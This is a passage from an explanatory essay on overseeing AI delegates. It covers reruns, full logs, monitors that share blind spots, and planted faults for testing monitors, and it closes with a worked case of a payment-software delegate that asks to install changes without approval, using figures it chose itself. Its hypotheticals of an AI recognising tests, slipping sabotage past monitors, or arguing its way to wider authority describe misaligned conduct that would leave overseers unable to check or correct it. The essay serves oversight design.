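Rerunning a delegate's decision with changed details can reveal motives, which records rarely do. Senate staff could show that CIA briefings were wrong but seldom that the briefer knew it. Suppose a delegate recommends one supplier over another and says price was the reason. Reviewers can rerun the decision with the prices swapped. If the delegate still picks the same supplier, price was probably not the main reason. Reviewers can then keep changing one detail at a time until the choice changes.

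Repetition also makes rare behavior easier to find. If a delegate would misuse a password in 1% of similar situations, 300 independent runs have about a 95% chance of showing the misuse at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A human employee might face such a situation only a few times in a career.

Developers can also record every word a delegate reads and writes, and every action it takes. No regulator has ever had such a complete record of a company. Developers can also examine the delegate's activations, which regulators can't do with a bank manager, although tools for examining a model's internals have had mixed results in auditing games. Other AI systems can read records that are far too long for people to read.

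Together, these advantages could make a cooperative developer's AI delegate easier to oversee than a human agency of equal ability, but each has a limit. Reruns are informative only if the delegate treats them as real, and a model that recognizes a test may not. Reruns also require the developer to preserve the model, which OpenAI had not done in a form METR could use. A complete log is useful only if its reader can recognize a problem.

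### When the checkers share the fault

If people can't read the logs, they have to trust the AI systems that do. Those systems may have been trained on similar data in similar ways, so they may miss the same things.

A second monitor may therefore add less than it seems to. Suppose each of two monitors misses 10% of serious sabotage. If their errors are independent, only 1% will get past both. If the second misses half of what the first misses, 5% will get past both. If the monitors are copies of one model, the second may add almost nothing.

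This problem may be getting worse. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models tend to make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, and that AI judges favor models similar to themselves. Using monitors from different developers should help, but perhaps less than expected.

A weaker AI monitor may be a better choice than another powerful one, because developers have more reason to believe it isn't capable of sophisticated deception, though it will also miss more. The most independent checks often come from outside AI, such as a bank's record of a payment, a program that verifies a proof, or a customer who complains that a website is down, because these don't share a model's training.

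Developers can also measure how much their monitors overlap by hiding known faults in a delegate's work and recording which ones each monitor catches. The FBI could have tested its Woods Procedures this way, with errors planted in practice applications. But the results apply only to the kinds of fault that people thought to plant, and a more capable delegate may invent others.

### A delegate asks for wider authority

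Suppose a company uses an AI delegate to maintain the software that handles its customers' payments. An engineer has to approve every change. After six months, the delegate asks to install changes without approval. It says that it has made 2,000 changes, that only ten caused problems, and that waiting for approval now causes more trouble than it prevents.

All of this may be true, but the delegate chose the figures and decided what counts as a problem. The company should use its account as a list of claims to check, and look for evidence that doesn't depend on it:

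| Evidence | Where it comes from | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of changes | A numbered log on a machine the delegate can't reach | Whether 2,000 is the real total | It says nothing about quality |
| Failed or incorrect payments | The company's bank and its customers | Whether only ten changes caused trouble | Hidden faults may not have caused any failures yet |
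| A random sample of changes | Engineers, with help from another developer's AI model | How many changes contain a fault | The reviewers may miss subtle faults |
| Reruns in a copy of the system | Testers who offer the delegate chances to misuse the new authority | How it behaves when nobody has to approve its work | It may recognize the test |

Suppose the bank's records support the delegate's claim, and the engineers examine 150 randomly chosen changes without finding a harmful one. If they could recognize every harmful change they examined, the company could be 95% confident that at most about 2% of all the changes were harmful.

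The company also tests the engineers by giving them 20 changes with known faults, and they catch only 12. At that detection rate, the limit rises to about 3.3%, or 66 of the 2,000 changes. The true figure could be higher still if the delegate can hide faults better than the people who designed the test. A clean sample is therefore weaker evidence when the reviewers miss more faults, even though they had full access to the code.

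This evidence is good enough for some kinds of authority. The company could let the delegate change its website's layout without approval, because mistakes there are visible and easy to reverse. It should probably still require approval for changes that could send customers' money to the wrong account. Even if reviewers caught every harmful change, the company would need to see about 3,000 changes without a harmful one to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 were harmful. For some mistakes, that rate would still be far too high.

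The company should grant the authority for perhaps three months at a time and keep checking a random 10% of the changes. The grant should also lapse if the company replaces the underlying model or gives it new tools, because the evidence is about the old system. The FAA official who let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual was judging a version Boeing had already replaced.

Suppose none of this evidence exists. The only log is one the delegate can edit, the bank doesn't separate errors by cause, and nobody has time to examine a sample. The company shouldn't treat the missing evidence as a sign that the delegate is dishonest, because it never told the delegate to keep better records. But it should still refuse the request. An engineer can keep approving changes, so refusing only causes some delay, which the company can use to set up a separate log and start taking samples.

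The company can refuse today because it still has engineers who could maintain the payment software. If it grants the request and lets those engineers go, it may become one of the overseers that can't realistically refuse.
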